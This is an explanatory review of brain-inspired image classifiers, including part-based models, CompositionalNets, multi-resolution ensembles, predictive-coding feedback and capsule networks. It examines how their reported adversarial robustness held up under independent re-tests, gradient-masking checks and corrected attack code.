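### How a part-based classifier decides

A part-based classifier first uses a segmentation network to label every pixel as background or as a particular part, such as a bird's wing. A much simpler second stage then chooses the category from this map of parts, without seeing the original image. The design follows Biederman's theory of recognition by components, but uses everyday parts such as heads and wheels instead of geons.

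Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, wrote the second stage by hand. Their system, ROCK, has a list of rules for each category, and each rule names two parts that should touch. The score of a category is

Σᵣ *w*ᵣ × *m*ᵣ × *P*ᵣ,

where *m*ᵣ is 1 if the two parts in rule *r* are present and touching, and 0 otherwise. *P*ᵣ is the network's confidence in the two parts, added up over all the points they cover. The weight *w*ᵣ reflects how often the two parts touch in the training images of that category.

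Suppose a picture of a bird has a torso covering 200 points, a head covering 60, a wing covering 100 and legs covering 40, all detected with a confidence of 1. The rules for "bird" are head–torso, with a weight of 0.5, torso–wing, with 0.3, and torso–legs, with 0.2. The score for "bird" is 0.5 × 260 + 0.3 × 300 + 0.2 × 240 = 268. If the network mistakes the head for a cat's head, the first rule fails and the score drops to 138. The network still chooses "bird", because "cat" scores 0 when the cat's head isn't touching a cat's torso.

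This protection disappears if an attacker can alter several parts. Turning both the head and the torso into a cat's makes every bird rule fail, while a cat rule with a weight of 0.5 scores 130. An attacker with a small sticker might not be able to change both parts, but an adversarial perturbation can, because it covers the whole picture. The usual limit on the perturbation applies to each pixel separately, so altering the torso leaves just as much room to alter the head. Parts therefore help against such perturbations only if it is hard to make the network mistake one category's parts for another's.

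### Results under attack

Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the hand-written rules with a tiny trained classifier. Their model shrinks the map of parts to a 4 by 4 grid, and the classifier sees only this grid. It is barely larger than the ResNet-50 they compared it with. Training minimises

(1 − *c*) × classification loss + *c* × segmentation loss,

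so *c* sets how much the part labels matter. A second version, which summarises each part by its position and size, gave similar results.

Both systems needed photographs with hand-drawn outlines of the parts, which existed for only a few categories. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended these labels to all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Its classifier, MPM, is an ordinary ResNet-50 with small extra layers that predict the parts from the network's internal activity at three resolutions. These layers encourage the network to represent parts during training, and the researchers remove them afterwards.

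The table compares each design with a similar network that learned only category labels. All the robust accuracies come from AutoAttack.

| Design and test images | Adversarial training | Pixel limit | Ordinary network, clean / robust | Part-based network, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCK, 125 ImageNet categories | None | 1/255 | 66.3% / 4.8% | 66.7% / 9.2% |
| ROCK, same images | Standard | 8/255 | 50.9% / 10.4% | 51.6% / 11.8% |
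| ROCK, same images | Stronger recipe | 8/255 | 53.5% / 9.7% | 54.5% / 17.3% |
| Sitawarin's model, 11 broad categories | None | 8/255 | 92.9% / 0.0% | 95.2% / 0.0% |
| Sitawarin's model, same images | Standard | 8/255 | 74.7% / 37.7% | 85.6% / 39.4% |
| Sitawarin's model, same images | TRADES | 8/255 | 90.6% / 7.7% | 90.9% / 19.8% |
| MPM, 1,000 ImageNet categories | Standard | 4/255 | 67.1% / 38.1% | 67.8% / 39.1% |

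Adversarial training accounts for most of the robustness. Without it, Sitawarin's part-based model got every attacked image wrong at 8/255, just like the ordinary network. Adversarial training raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack to 37.7 per cent, and the part-based design added 1.7 points. ROCK had an advantage without adversarial training, but only against perturbations an eighth of the usual size.

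Without adversarial training, ROCK kept 9.2 per cent accuracy at 1/255, while the ordinary version of the same network, with standard adversarial training, kept 27.0 per cent at 4/255. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, reports that ROCK is much more robust than conventional defences, which is incorrect if adversarial training counts as one.

On Sitawarin's 11 categories, adversarial training reduced the ordinary network's clean accuracy by 18.2 points and the part-based network's by only 9.6. TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy, can exchange that extra clean accuracy for robustness. The two TRADES networks in the table have nearly equal clean accuracy, and the part-based one is 12.1 points more robust, but the ordinary network has little robustness at that setting. At a setting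 that gives more weight to robustness, both had 83.4 per cent clean accuracy, and the part-based network's robust accuracy was 6.8 points higher.

The same group obtained larger gains in clean accuracy when telling people from vehicles in street scenes. With standard adversarial training, adding parts raised clean accuracy from 79.5 to 94.8 per cent and robust accuracy from 68.4 to 70.2 per cent. On five categories from the PASCAL-Part dataset, the gains were only 2.5 points on clean images and 0.7 under attack.

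### Separating the labels from the design

Sitawarin's model differs from an ordinary network in both its structure and the extra labels it learns from. To separate the two effects, Sitawarin and colleagues trained the part-based structure without any part labels, by setting *c* to zero. With standard adversarial training, it reached 76.9 per cent accuracy on clean images and 39.6 per cent under attack. Adding the part labels raised clean accuracy to 85.6 per cent but barely changed robust accuracy, which was 39.4 per cent. In this comparison, the small gain in robust accuracy over an ordinary network therefore came from the structure, while most of the gain in clean accuracy came from the labels.

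The labels may still improve robustness. The researchers chose *c* to keep the part-based model's robust accuracy close to the ordinary network's, so any benefit from the labels was likely to appear in clean accuracy. The TRADES results suggest that some of that clean accuracy could be exchanged for robustness, but the researchers did not repeat the separation with TRADES.

Much of the labels' benefit may also come from showing the network where the object is, rather than from dividing it into parts. When Sitawarin's group trained the model on outlines of whole objects, its best result was 83.5 per cent accuracy on clean images and 39.2 per cent under attack. By this comparison, locating the object accounted for 6.6 of the 8.7 points that part labels added to clean accuracy, and dividing it into parts added the other 2.1.

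ROCK's results are harder to interpret because of gradient masking. Its rules give a yes-or-no answer about whether two parts touch, which has no useful gradient. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore designed five attacks on the segmentation network and on the parts of the score that do have a gradient, and reported the lowest accuracy. They also tried attacks that use only the system's answers. On ten categories of everyday objects, one of these left ROCK with 52.3 per cent accuracy at 8/255. AutoAttack, guided by the best of the five attacks, reduced accuracy to 5.7 per cent at the smaller limit of 2/255, so the attack without gradients missed most of the damaging perturbations, and the high accuracy under it is not good evidence of robustness.

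The group also removed ROCK's components one at a time, without adversarial training. On the 125 categories, under a gradient-based attack with a limit of 0.5/255, accuracy was

- 23.1 per cent for the ordinary network
- 24.9 per cent for a network that segmented whole objects
- 27.9 per cent for one that segmented parts
- 30.9 per cent with the rules about touching parts
- 31.3 per cent with the rules weighted by how common they are.

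Part labels helped here before the group added any rules. The next 3 points came with the gradient-blocking step, so they could partly reflect a weaker attack. The 2026 paper on PartImageNet++, which shares its first and last authors with the ROCK paper, acknowledges that this step may have led to an overestimate of ROCK's robustness.

MPM avoids this problem because it is an ordinary ResNet-50 when tested. Its gain of 1 point at 4/255 is only about the size of the sampling error for a single accuracy measured on 10,000 images. The rise in its average over four types and sizes of attack, from 19.3 to 20.8 per cent, is more convincing because the margin of error on each average was below half a point. But the ordinary network already beat the best earlier adversarially trained ResNet-50 by 2.2 points on this average, so changes to the training procedure contributed more than the parts did.

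The benefit also depended on how the researchers used the labels. Predicting parts only from the network's last block gave 36.9 per cent at 4/255, below the 38.1 per cent of the network without part labels. So did using all three resolutions without the connections that pass information from later blocks back to earlier ones. Labels for whole objects gave 37.3 per cent. Adding correct part labels is therefore not enough to make a network more robust.

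Finally, Li, Liu and colleagues used the error consistency test from Geirhos's group to measure how closely the networks' mistakes matched people's. The score rose from 0.195 to 0.204 with part labels alone, to 0.252 with adversarial training alone, and to 0.261 with both. Part labels made the network slightly more human-like, but adversarial training, which includes no model of human vision, had about six times the effect.

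### Corruptions and misleading backgrounds

Building in object parts modestly improved accuracy on common corruptions, even without adversarial training. Sitawarin's group trained ten networks of each kind, and the part-based models averaged 85.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.3 for ResNet-50. About 1 point of this gap also appears on clean images. ROCK reached 40.4 per cent on its harder set of categories, compared with 38.2 for the ordinary version of its network. Adversarial training lowered ROCK's score to 30.6. Its average accuracy on noisy images barely changed, but it did worse on most kinds of blur, and its accuracy in fog fell from 32.7 to 3.1 per cent.

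The gain was larger when the group pasted objects onto backgrounds from other categories, with accuracy rising from 58.6 to 65.1 per cent. A model that learns to label the background separately naturally does well on this test, though outlines of whole objects might provide much of the same benefit.

### Hidden parts

A part-based prior is better suited to partial occlusion, where something hides part of an object, than to adversarial perturbations. If a lamppost hides a car's front wheel, the other parts still look the same. The CompositionalNets that Adam Kortylewski and colleagues introduced in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) take advantage of this. They keep the convolutional layers of an ordinary CNN but replace its final classifier with a model of which features each kind of object should have at each position.

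At each position, the model attributes the features it finds either to the object or to something in front of it, whichever fits better. Suppose it scores the fit at each position, with scores closer to zero being better. In a picture of a car, three visible positions each score −1 for "car" and −3 for "bus". A fourth position, where a lamppost hides a wheel, scores −12 for "car" and happens to score −1 for "bus". The totals are −15 for "car" and −10 for "bus", so the bus wins. If the model can instead explain any position as an obstacle, at a score of −4, the hidden wheel lowers the total for "car" by only 4 instead of 12. The car then wins with −7, while the bus stays at −10.

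Kortylewski and colleagues found that CompositionalNets classified partly hidden objects more reliably than a standard CNN, even when the CNN had seen heavily occluded objects in training. CompositionalNets also kept high accuracy on fully visible objects and could locate the obstacle, despite training only on category labels. They are a cleaner test of an architectural prior than ROCK or MPM because their part structure didn't come with extra hand-drawn labels.

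An adversarial patch resembles an object blocking part of the view, since the attacker can change a small region freely but can't change the rest. *Robustness Out of the Box* (2020) reports that CompositionalNets resist such patches without any adversarial training. The attacks were black-box, so an attacker with access to the network's gradients might do better. The networks had trouble telling similar categories apart. Fine-tuning the parts raised accuracy on such categories by nearly 15 points, and combining the model with a standard network raised it to 93 per cent, but each step reduced robustness. Distinguishing two similar objects may depend on one small detail, which a model that can ignore any small region as an obstruction may also ignore.

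### Feature binding

A map of parts doesn't show how a network should keep track of which features belong together. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. For example, a system that detects red, green, a circle and a square still has to work out whether the circle is red or green. According to *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), recent networks are good at grouping neighbouring regions into objects but often fail to connect an attribute such as texture with the right object.

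In 2022 Niels Leadholm and Simon Stringer tested a form of hierarchical binding as a defence against adversarial attacks. An ordinary CNN's final classifier receives only the most abstract features, without information about which edges produced them. Leadholm and Stringer gave the classifier lower-level information as well, in a form meant to link edges to the larger shapes they belong to. The networks became more robust to many kinds of attack, especially black-box ones, but a strong enough attacker could still defeat them. The gain seemed to come from keeping low-level information in general, not from recording which edges had produced which shape. This weakens the case that binding itself improved robustness.

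### Choosing the broad category first

Classifiers can also be built around the category hierarchy. In *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) trained one network to choose a broad group and a separate network for each group to choose the exact label. Ruling out the other groups can make the final choice more secure. For example, if a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.40, "truck" 0.35 and "dog" 0.25, "cat" leads by 0.05. Once the first network has ruled out vehicles, the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" rescale to about 0.62 and 0.38, and the lead grows to 0.23.

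But an attacker can now produce a wrong label by fooling either network, so the system is only guaranteed to be as robust as the weaker one. To account for this, Chandrasekaran and colleagues attacked the first network and, if that failed, attacked the second.

One study divided CIFAR-10's ten classes into living and non-living things and trained every network adversarially. Its two-step classifier had a robust accuracy of 45.46 per cent, compared with 38.77 per cent for its single network, and was also more accurate on clean images. However, another group's adversarially trained single network had reached 44.72 per cent, so much of the gain could reflect a weak baseline. On handwritten digits, where the study grouped the classes by how similarly a network represented them, the two-step design lowered robust accuracy from 87.13 to 84.72 per cent.

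They had more success with road signs, but they used a second sensor. A laser scanner measured each sign's shape, and the system then used a camera image to choose among signs of that shape. Stickers on a sign can mislead a camera but don't change the sign's outline. The group measured robustness with a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and can prove, with high confidence, that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. At the lowest noise level, the share of triangular signs correctly certified rose from 71.6 to 76.5 per cent, but the two designs had comparable certified accuracy over all the signs. The scanner protected the first step, but an attacker who could move points in its measurements by a few centimetres often fooled it.

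### Counting severe mistakes separately

Deciding the broad category first is more useful for preventing severe mistakes than for preventing mistakes in general. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) makes this the explicit goal. Its network also has one part for the broad category and several for the narrow ones, all trained with adversarial defences. The probability of a label is

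*P*(label) = *P*(broad category) × *P*(label, given that broad category).

Ordinary robust accuracy can't show whether such a design works. Suppose an attack on 100 pictures leaves two classifiers with 40 correct answers each. The first puts 30 of its 60 misclassified pictures in the right broad category, and the second puts 50 there. Both have a robust accuracy of 40 per cent, but at the level of broad categories the first scores 70 per cent and the second 90.

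A fair measure of severe errors needs an attack that searches specifically for labels outside the correct broad category. A standard attack stops when it finds any wrong label, and the easiest error is often a similar category, such as spaniel instead of terrier. It may never test whether the image of the terrier can be misclassified as a fire engine, so counting its severe errors will make the classifier look safer than it is.

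Chandrasekaran's results on CIFAR-10 illustrate the difference between the two measures. Under attack, the first network distinguished living from non-living things correctly 84.25 per cent of the time, but the complete system got the exact label right only 45.46 per cent of the time. Most of the errors were thus within the correct broad group. The tree doesn't fully explain this pattern, because the researchers chose the two groups based on the mistakes of an adversarially trained single network, which already tended to confuse animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles.

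Multiplying the probabilities, as the 2021 design does, can also override a correct choice between broad categories. Suppose the network gives "animal" 0.6 and "vehicle" 0.4, but splits the 0.6 evenly among six animals, so each gets 0.1. If it assigns "car" 90 per cent of the vehicle probability, "car" gets 0.36 and wins. A classifier that has to avoid severe mistakes could choose "animal" first and then pick among the animals, as Chandrasekaran's does, or answer "animal" and leave the exact label open.

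### What part labels cost, and what kind of prior they are

Labelling object parts takes far more work than building a category tree, which only requires grouping the class labels. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on PartImageNet++, or roughly five minutes for each of the 91,000 newly labelled images. At that rate, labelling the whole ImageNet training set would take more than 110,000 hours. The researchers instead trained a segmentation network on the labelled images and used it to label the rest. The hand-drawn labels alone were not enough, since MPM trained with only those reached 33.0 per cent accuracy at 4/255, 5 points below the network without part labels.

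Sitawarin's group likewise found that machine-made labels could replace 90 per cent of the hand-drawn ones with almost no loss. Rough labels also worked well on their 11 categories. With a box around each part instead of an exact outline, the model had a clean accuracy of 84.1 per cent and a robust accuracy of 39.7 per cent.

Labelling parts also requires decisions that can't be made from the photographs alone. For PartImageNet++, the researchers took lists of parts from Wikidata, an online database, and asked volunteers which parts mattered to them when recognising an object. The volunteers thought a ram needed horns as well as a head, body, feet and tail. A flatworm has no obvious parts, so the whole animal is labelled as a single part.

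Only some of these designs build in an architectural prior. ROCK does so through its rules, and Sitawarin's model does so through the narrow connection between its two stages, which lets the classifier use only the map of parts. MPM does not, because the finished network has exactly the same structure as an ordinary ResNet-50. Its part labels act as a soft prior through the training objective, and they are also extra data. Comparing MPM with a network that never saw those labels therefore shows what 8,000 hours of human labelling can add, not whether a human-like structure is better than an ordinary one. Sitawarin and colleagues leave open whether the same effort would improve robustness more if it went into additional training images.

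## Independent re-tests of multi-scale, feedback and capsule networks

Inventors usually run the first robustness tests on their own brain-inspired classifiers, and they have less reason than a rival to break them. Other researchers have re-tested several designs with large reported gains, and the gains shrank each time. The reasons ranged from gradient masking to a poorly chosen CNN for comparison.

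### One image at four resolutions

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) bases a defence loosely on eye movements. The eye constantly makes tiny involuntary jumps, and resolution and colour sensitivity decrease away from the centre of gaze, so the brain receives many slightly different versions of the same object. The classifier receives several versions of each image at once. It takes a 32 by 32 pixel image, makes copies 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, and gives each copy random noise, a small shift and slight changes of contrast and colour. It then enlarges the copies to the same size and stacks them, so the network has 12 input channels instead of the usual three.

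The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer of a ResNet-152 and found that attacks on the final answer left most of the earlier layers unaffected. When an attack made the network classify a dog as a car, the classifiers on the middle layers still predicted a dog. The defence therefore combines the predictions from different layers using a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to stop a few wrong predictions from deciding the result.

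Suppose four layers give these scores, and an attack has fooled the last one:

| Layer | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 |

The average score is 2.5 for "dog" and 4.25 for "car", so a plain average gives the wrong answer. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from both of its scores. This leaves "dog" with 0, 0, 0 and −12, and "car" with −2, −2, −1 and 0. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which changes nothing because both of those scores are already 0. Finally, it takes the third-highest score for each class, which is 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so "dog" wins.

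Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of 72 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, without adversarial training. They tested with a version of AutoAttack for classifiers with random components, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The best adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scored 73.7 and 42.7 per cent at the time. On CIFAR-10, the four resolutions alone gave 41 per cent, the vote among layers raised this to 53, and combining three separately trained copies of the whole system raised it to 72. The 72 per cent figure comes from only 128 test images, so its margin of error is about 8 points either way.

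### What the re-test found

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the defence with the code its inventors released and tested it on 100 images from each dataset.

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Adaptive evaluation, limit 8/255 | 10.9% | 13.6% |

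The results in the second row match those the inventors published with their code, so the group reproduced the defence correctly. The drop from the second row to the third comes from a better search for perturbations of the same size.

Zhang and colleagues found two causes of gradient masking. The random changes to the image made the loss jump up and down between neighbouring images, so a search that followed the gradient soon got stuck. CrossMax also hid the direction the search needed to follow, which made damaging perturbations harder to find but did not remove them. When Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, they found such perturbations much more reliably, and many of these also fooled the original defence.

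An existing check could have revealed the problem. It retrains the last layer of a classifier so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial image close by, then runs the evaluation on the retrained classifier. A sound evaluation should find an adversarial image every time, but the original evaluation did so only 60 per cent of the time.

The first version of the re-test reported that the defence had almost no robustness, but Fort could not reproduce this. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) traced the result to a fault in the attack code. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit on pixel changes from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The largest change to a pixel therefore grew from 8/255 after one round to about 31/255 after four, and could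 reach 160/255, or 63 per cent of the brightness range. The re-test's first author agreed with Fort's diagnosis in December 2024, and its senior author, Florian Tramèr, apologised publicly. In the corrected version, the researchers thank Fort for finding the bug and add results from a second team that had been evaluating the defence at the same time. They now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

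The corrected figures apply to the released version of the defence. The inventors had not released the larger models behind their highest claims, which included 78 and 51 per cent with some adversarial training. Fort ran his own adaptive attacks on a stronger version that combined all 54 layers, and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20 per cent on CIFAR-100. That is better than the corrected 13.6 per cent, but if the figure is not far above 20, it is only about half what the best adversarially trained network had achieved.

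### Attacks that people can interpret

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had another reason to trust their defence. When they changed an image without any limit until the classifier called it a cat, cat-like features appeared, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network usually produces something that looks like noise. They proposed the interpretability-robustness hypothesis, that a model whose adversarial perturbations typically make sense to people will also be robust.

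The re-test is a counterexample because the defence's gradients matched human perception but its robust accuracy was low. Zhang and colleagues point out that many robust models have interpretable gradients, but a model with interpretable gradients need not be robust. They add that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also had interpretable gradients and low robust accuracy. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that building a perturbation from several resolutions was enough to make it interpretable, even against ordinary pretrained classifiers. Interpretable perturbations can therefore come from the way the system represents images, whether or not it is robust.

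Fort replied that some successful attacks might not be failures of the model. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the model did. If a perturbation within 8/255 changes what people see, a benchmark that keeps the original label marks the model wrong for giving the same answer as people. This is a fair objection to the benchmark, but two images and a restricted choice of answers can't show how often it applies. The re-test found that some of its perturbations were interpretable and others did not seem to be.

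### A similar claim from 2026

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report even higher figures without adversarial training: 76.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 50.4 per cent on CIFAR-100, again at 8/255. Their network replaces ordinary units with oscillators, which are vectors of length 1 that keep turning. In the main version, each vector has two dimensions and so behaves like the hand of a clock. The image pushes each hand in some direction, and neighbouring hands pull on it through learned connections. In the simplest case, a neighbour at angle θ′ pulls a hand at angle θ with a strength proportional to

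sin(θ′ − θ).

If a perturbation turns one hand by 30 degrees, each neighbour that hasn't moved pulls it back with half the maximum strength. This coupling can stop a local disturbance from growing as it passes through the network.

Before training on labels, the network learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another. The oscillators alone scored 65.0 per cent on CIFAR-10, and this pretraining added 11.6 points. The same pretraining gave an ordinary ResNet almost no robustness, so in these experiments the benefit depends on the architecture.

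The oscillators start from random positions, and the main results come from the same variant of AutoAttack that had overestimated the robustness of the multi-scale defence. Habibi and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20 random starts and also tried stronger attacks, attacks without gradients and perturbations computed on another network. These checks address the randomness better than they address the possibility that the oscillators themselves hide the gradient. Moving from two-dimensional to four-dimensional oscillators improved clean accuracy but made robust accuracy collapse. The group takes this to mean that the dynamics protect the network only in a narrow range of settings. It could also mean that the two-dimensional version masks its gradients and the four-dimensional one doesn't. An adaptive evaluation by another group could help settle this.

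### Feedback and predictive coding

Predictive coding is a theory of how the brain uses its feedback connections. Higher areas send down a prediction of lower areas' activity, and the brain uses the difference between the prediction and the actual signal to correct the higher areas' interpretation. Huang, Gornet and colleagues built a version of this into a CNN called CNN-F (*Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, 2020).

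CNN-F first processes an image like an ordinary CNN. This gives provisional scores for the labels and a record of which units were active and where each pooled maximum came from. A second pathway runs in the opposite direction and uses this information to generate the early features that such an object should produce. The network then moves its actual features *h* part of the way towards the generated features *g*,

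*h* ← *h* + η(*g* − *h*),

and classifies again. If an attack has raised a feature to 0.9, the generated value is 0.3 and η is 0.5, the feature falls to 0.6. The correction helps only if the provisional scores are good enough. A network that is already certain it sees a cat will generate the features of a cat. To reduce this risk, CNN-F feeds back its scores for all the labels and not just its best guess.

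Huang and colleagues trained CNN-F and an ordinary CNN adversarially on CIFAR-10 and attacked both with perturbations of up to 8/255. They attacked CNN-F either through its first pass alone or through the whole feedback loop. The SPSA attack estimates the gradient by trying small changes to the image instead of calculating it directly.

| Attack | Ordinary CNN | CNN-F |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, first pass | 42.3% | 48.9% |
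| Exact gradient, whole loop | 42.3% | 49.4% |
| SPSA, first pass | 66.6% | 68.8% |
| SPSA, whole loop | 66.6% | 51.5% |

The inventors' claim is based on the lowest accuracy for each network, 48.9 per cent for CNN-F and 42.3 for the ordinary CNN. But under SPSA on the whole loop, CNN-F did 15 points worse than the ordinary CNN. Using the exact gradient lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by a further 24 points and CNN-F's by only 2, so CNN-F's gradients seem to have been much less useful to the attacker. An attack on the whole loop also uses more information than an attack on the first pass, so it should do at least as much damage. Huang and colleagues found that it did less, which they said was because they had to approximate some steps that have no gradient and because the repeated passes make the network very deep. Both are common causes of gradient masking, so the gain of 6.6 points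 may be too high.

When Machiraju and colleagues re-tested CNN-F, its robust accuracy was especially far below the figures its inventors had reported. They evidently used a version without adversarial training, because it correctly classified 91.7 per cent of artificially brightened images, while Huang's adversarially trained version correctly classified only 78.7 per cent of clean ones. Their result is therefore evidence against replacing adversarial training with feedback, but it doesn't directly test the 6.6-point gain from combining the two.

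CNN-F's gains on common corruptions held up better. Its accuracy on low-contrast images was 90.1 per cent, compared with 59.9 for its base network and 47.4 for an adversarially trained one. The cause may be normalisation rather than feedback. The theory behind CNN-F assumes that generated features have a constant overall size, and Huang and colleagues suggest normalising them to achieve this. Dividing features by their overall size largely cancels a change in contrast, much as the RetinaBlock's normalisation does, and it doesn't require feedback. Separating the two effects would require testing the normalisation in a purely feedforward network.

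*Predify* (2021) describes a way to add predictive coding to pretrained networks. Each layer's activity is repeatedly updated to reduce the error in predicting the layer below, and the feedback connections learn without labels. The method's inventors report that it made two such networks more robust to several kinds of natural and adversarial noise. No one seems to have done an independent adaptive evaluation, which would have to calculate gradients through all the repeated updates, the step that caused trouble for CNN-F.

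### Capsules and the choice of comparison

Sara Sabour and colleagues at Google introduced their capsule network in 2017 to represent how parts fit together into wholes. A capsule is a group of units whose combined output is a vector. The vector's length indicates how likely a feature or object is to be present, and its direction describes properties such as position and tilt. Gu, Tresp and Hu explain the design step by step in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (2021).

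Each lower capsule multiplies its vector by a learned matrix to predict the vector of every higher capsule. A capsule for a nose, for example, could predict where a face should be and how it should be tilted. If the capsules for the mouth and eyes predict the same face, the face is probably there. A procedure called dynamic routing strengthens such agreement. Every lower capsule *i* divides its output among the higher capsules *j* in the proportions

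*c*ᵢⱼ = exp(*b*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*b*ᵢₖ).

In each round, *b*ᵢⱼ increases by the dot product of the prediction and the higher capsule's current vector, which is large when the two point the same way. Suppose a lower capsule starts by giving each of two higher capsules a 50 per cent share. If the dot product is 1 for the first and 0 for the second in each round, the first capsule's share rises to 73 per cent after one round and 88 per cent after two.

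Sabour's group trained a capsule network on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested it on AffNIST, in which the digits are rotated, stretched, slanted and shifted. The capsule network classified 79 per cent of the AffNIST digits correctly and a CNN 66 per cent, although the two were about equally accurate on ordinary digits. This result helped convince many researchers that capsules are more robust.

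Gu and colleagues found that the CNN was a weak baseline because it ended in fully connected layers and had no step that averaged over positions. They built a simpler CNN from the capsule network's two convolutional layers, plus an average over all positions and an output layer. They stopped training it at the same accuracy on ordinary digits.

| Network | Weights | Accuracy on AffNIST |
|---|---|---|
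| Original CNN | 35.4 million | 66% |
| Original capsule network | 13.5 million | 79% |
| Best simplified capsule network, without routing | 7.5 million | 93.2% |
| Simple CNN with averaging | 5.3 million | 94.1% |

The simple CNN is 15 points better than the original capsule network, but its lead over the simplified capsule network is small compared with the variation between training runs. Averaging over positions, an old prior that needs little compute, worked better than routing.

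Removing components one at a time supports this explanation. Adding dynamic routing to the simplified capsule network lowered its accuracy from 93.6 to 90.1 per cent, and using separate prediction matrices for each position lowered it to 80.5. Gu and colleagues attribute the original 13-point advantage of capsules to larger filters, 9 by 9 instead of 5 by 5. Filter size explains only part of the advantage, because their own figures show a gap of about 4 points when both networks had 5 by 5 filters and about 9 points when both had 7 by 7.

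The comparison by Gu and colleagues doesn't cover adversarial robustness, despite its title. They considered the evidence too unsettled for a firm conclusion, since some groups had reported robust capsule networks while others had fooled them as easily as CNNs. In *RobCaps*, Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of robustness on digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. They compared DeepCaps, a deeper capsule network, with ResNet20, a small standard CNN.

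| Test | DeepCaps | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed digits | 87.6% | 96.4% |
| Transformed traffic signs | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| Transformed CIFAR-10 | 78.7% | 75.8% |
| Attacked digits, limit 0.05 | 1.2% | 86.8% |
| Attacked traffic signs, limit 0.02 | 50.4% | 19.0% |
| Attacked CIFAR-10, limit 0.005 | 37.5% | 1.4% |

Marchisio and colleagues conclude that capsules are more robust overall than a CNN with a similar number of weights. On transformed images, however, ResNet20 did better on two of the three datasets. Gu's explanation would predict this difference between the CNNs, because ResNet20 averages over positions, while the one that DeepCaps clearly beat ended in a fully connected layer.

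DeepCaps is much more robust to attack on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, but the attacks were standard and the perturbation limit on CIFAR-10 was only about 1.3/255. Capsule networks pass each vector through a function that compresses its length *n* to *n*²/(1 + *n*²). The slope of this function is 0.5 at a length of 1 and 0.06 at a length of 3, so a confident capsule, which has a long vector, passes back very little gradient. Without an adaptive evaluation, it is hard to tell how much of the advantage is real.

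Marchisio's group also found that routing contributes little to robustness. A later thesis, *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), cites work showing that every routing method proposed by that point did worse than uniform or random routing. Capsule networks' ability to cope with transformed images therefore did not come from routing, the part of the design that most directly represented a part-whole hierarchy.

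### Networks that process the whole before the details

Navon's finding that people perceive global form before detail has inspired several networks that work from coarse to fine. *Top-Down Networks* (Lelekas, Tomen and colleagues, 2020) reverses the fine-to-coarse order of an ordinary CNN. The network starts with a small, blurred copy of the image, then repeatedly enlarges its internal maps and adds finer copies of the image. Each unit in its first layer covers about as much of the image as a unit in the last layer of the original CNN.

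Lelekas and colleagues attacked reversed and ordinary networks using a standard software package at its default settings. The reversed networks lost less accuracy under most attacks, but had no advantage when the attack moved or rotated the image. The group also perturbed one resolution at a time. On CIFAR-10, the reversed network was most vulnerable to changes in the sharpest copy of the image, so it can still be attacked through the fine detail it needs for accuracy.

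Rezvani, Shekarizeh and Sabokrou (2023), in *Global-Local Processing in Convolutional Neural Networks*, added a second, much smaller network alongside an ordinary CNN. The second network receives a blurred image, with the amount of blur chosen separately for each picture. On large circles and squares made of small ones, it classified the large shape correctly 86 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for ResNet-18 and 50 per cent for guessing. It classified the small shapes correctly only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for ResNet-18, which is why the full system combines both networks.

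On Caltech101, a set of photographs in 101 categories, adding the global network to ResNet-18 raised clean accuracy from 86.4 to 91.2 per cent. Under a multi-step gradient attack with a perturbation limit of 0.005, accuracy rose from 16.7 to 46.7 per cent. At a limit of 0.05, slightly above the usual 8/255, it rose from 3.8 to 9.8 per cent. The global network therefore helps mainly at small limits, as VOneNet does.

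Rezvani's group also used a single-step attack, and one result shows how weak it is. A version based on another CNN, InceptionV3, still had 41 per cent accuracy at a limit of 0.5. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, changes of up to 0.5 can turn every picture the same plain grey, so accuracy should have collapsed. The multi-step attack reduced accuracy to 5 per cent.

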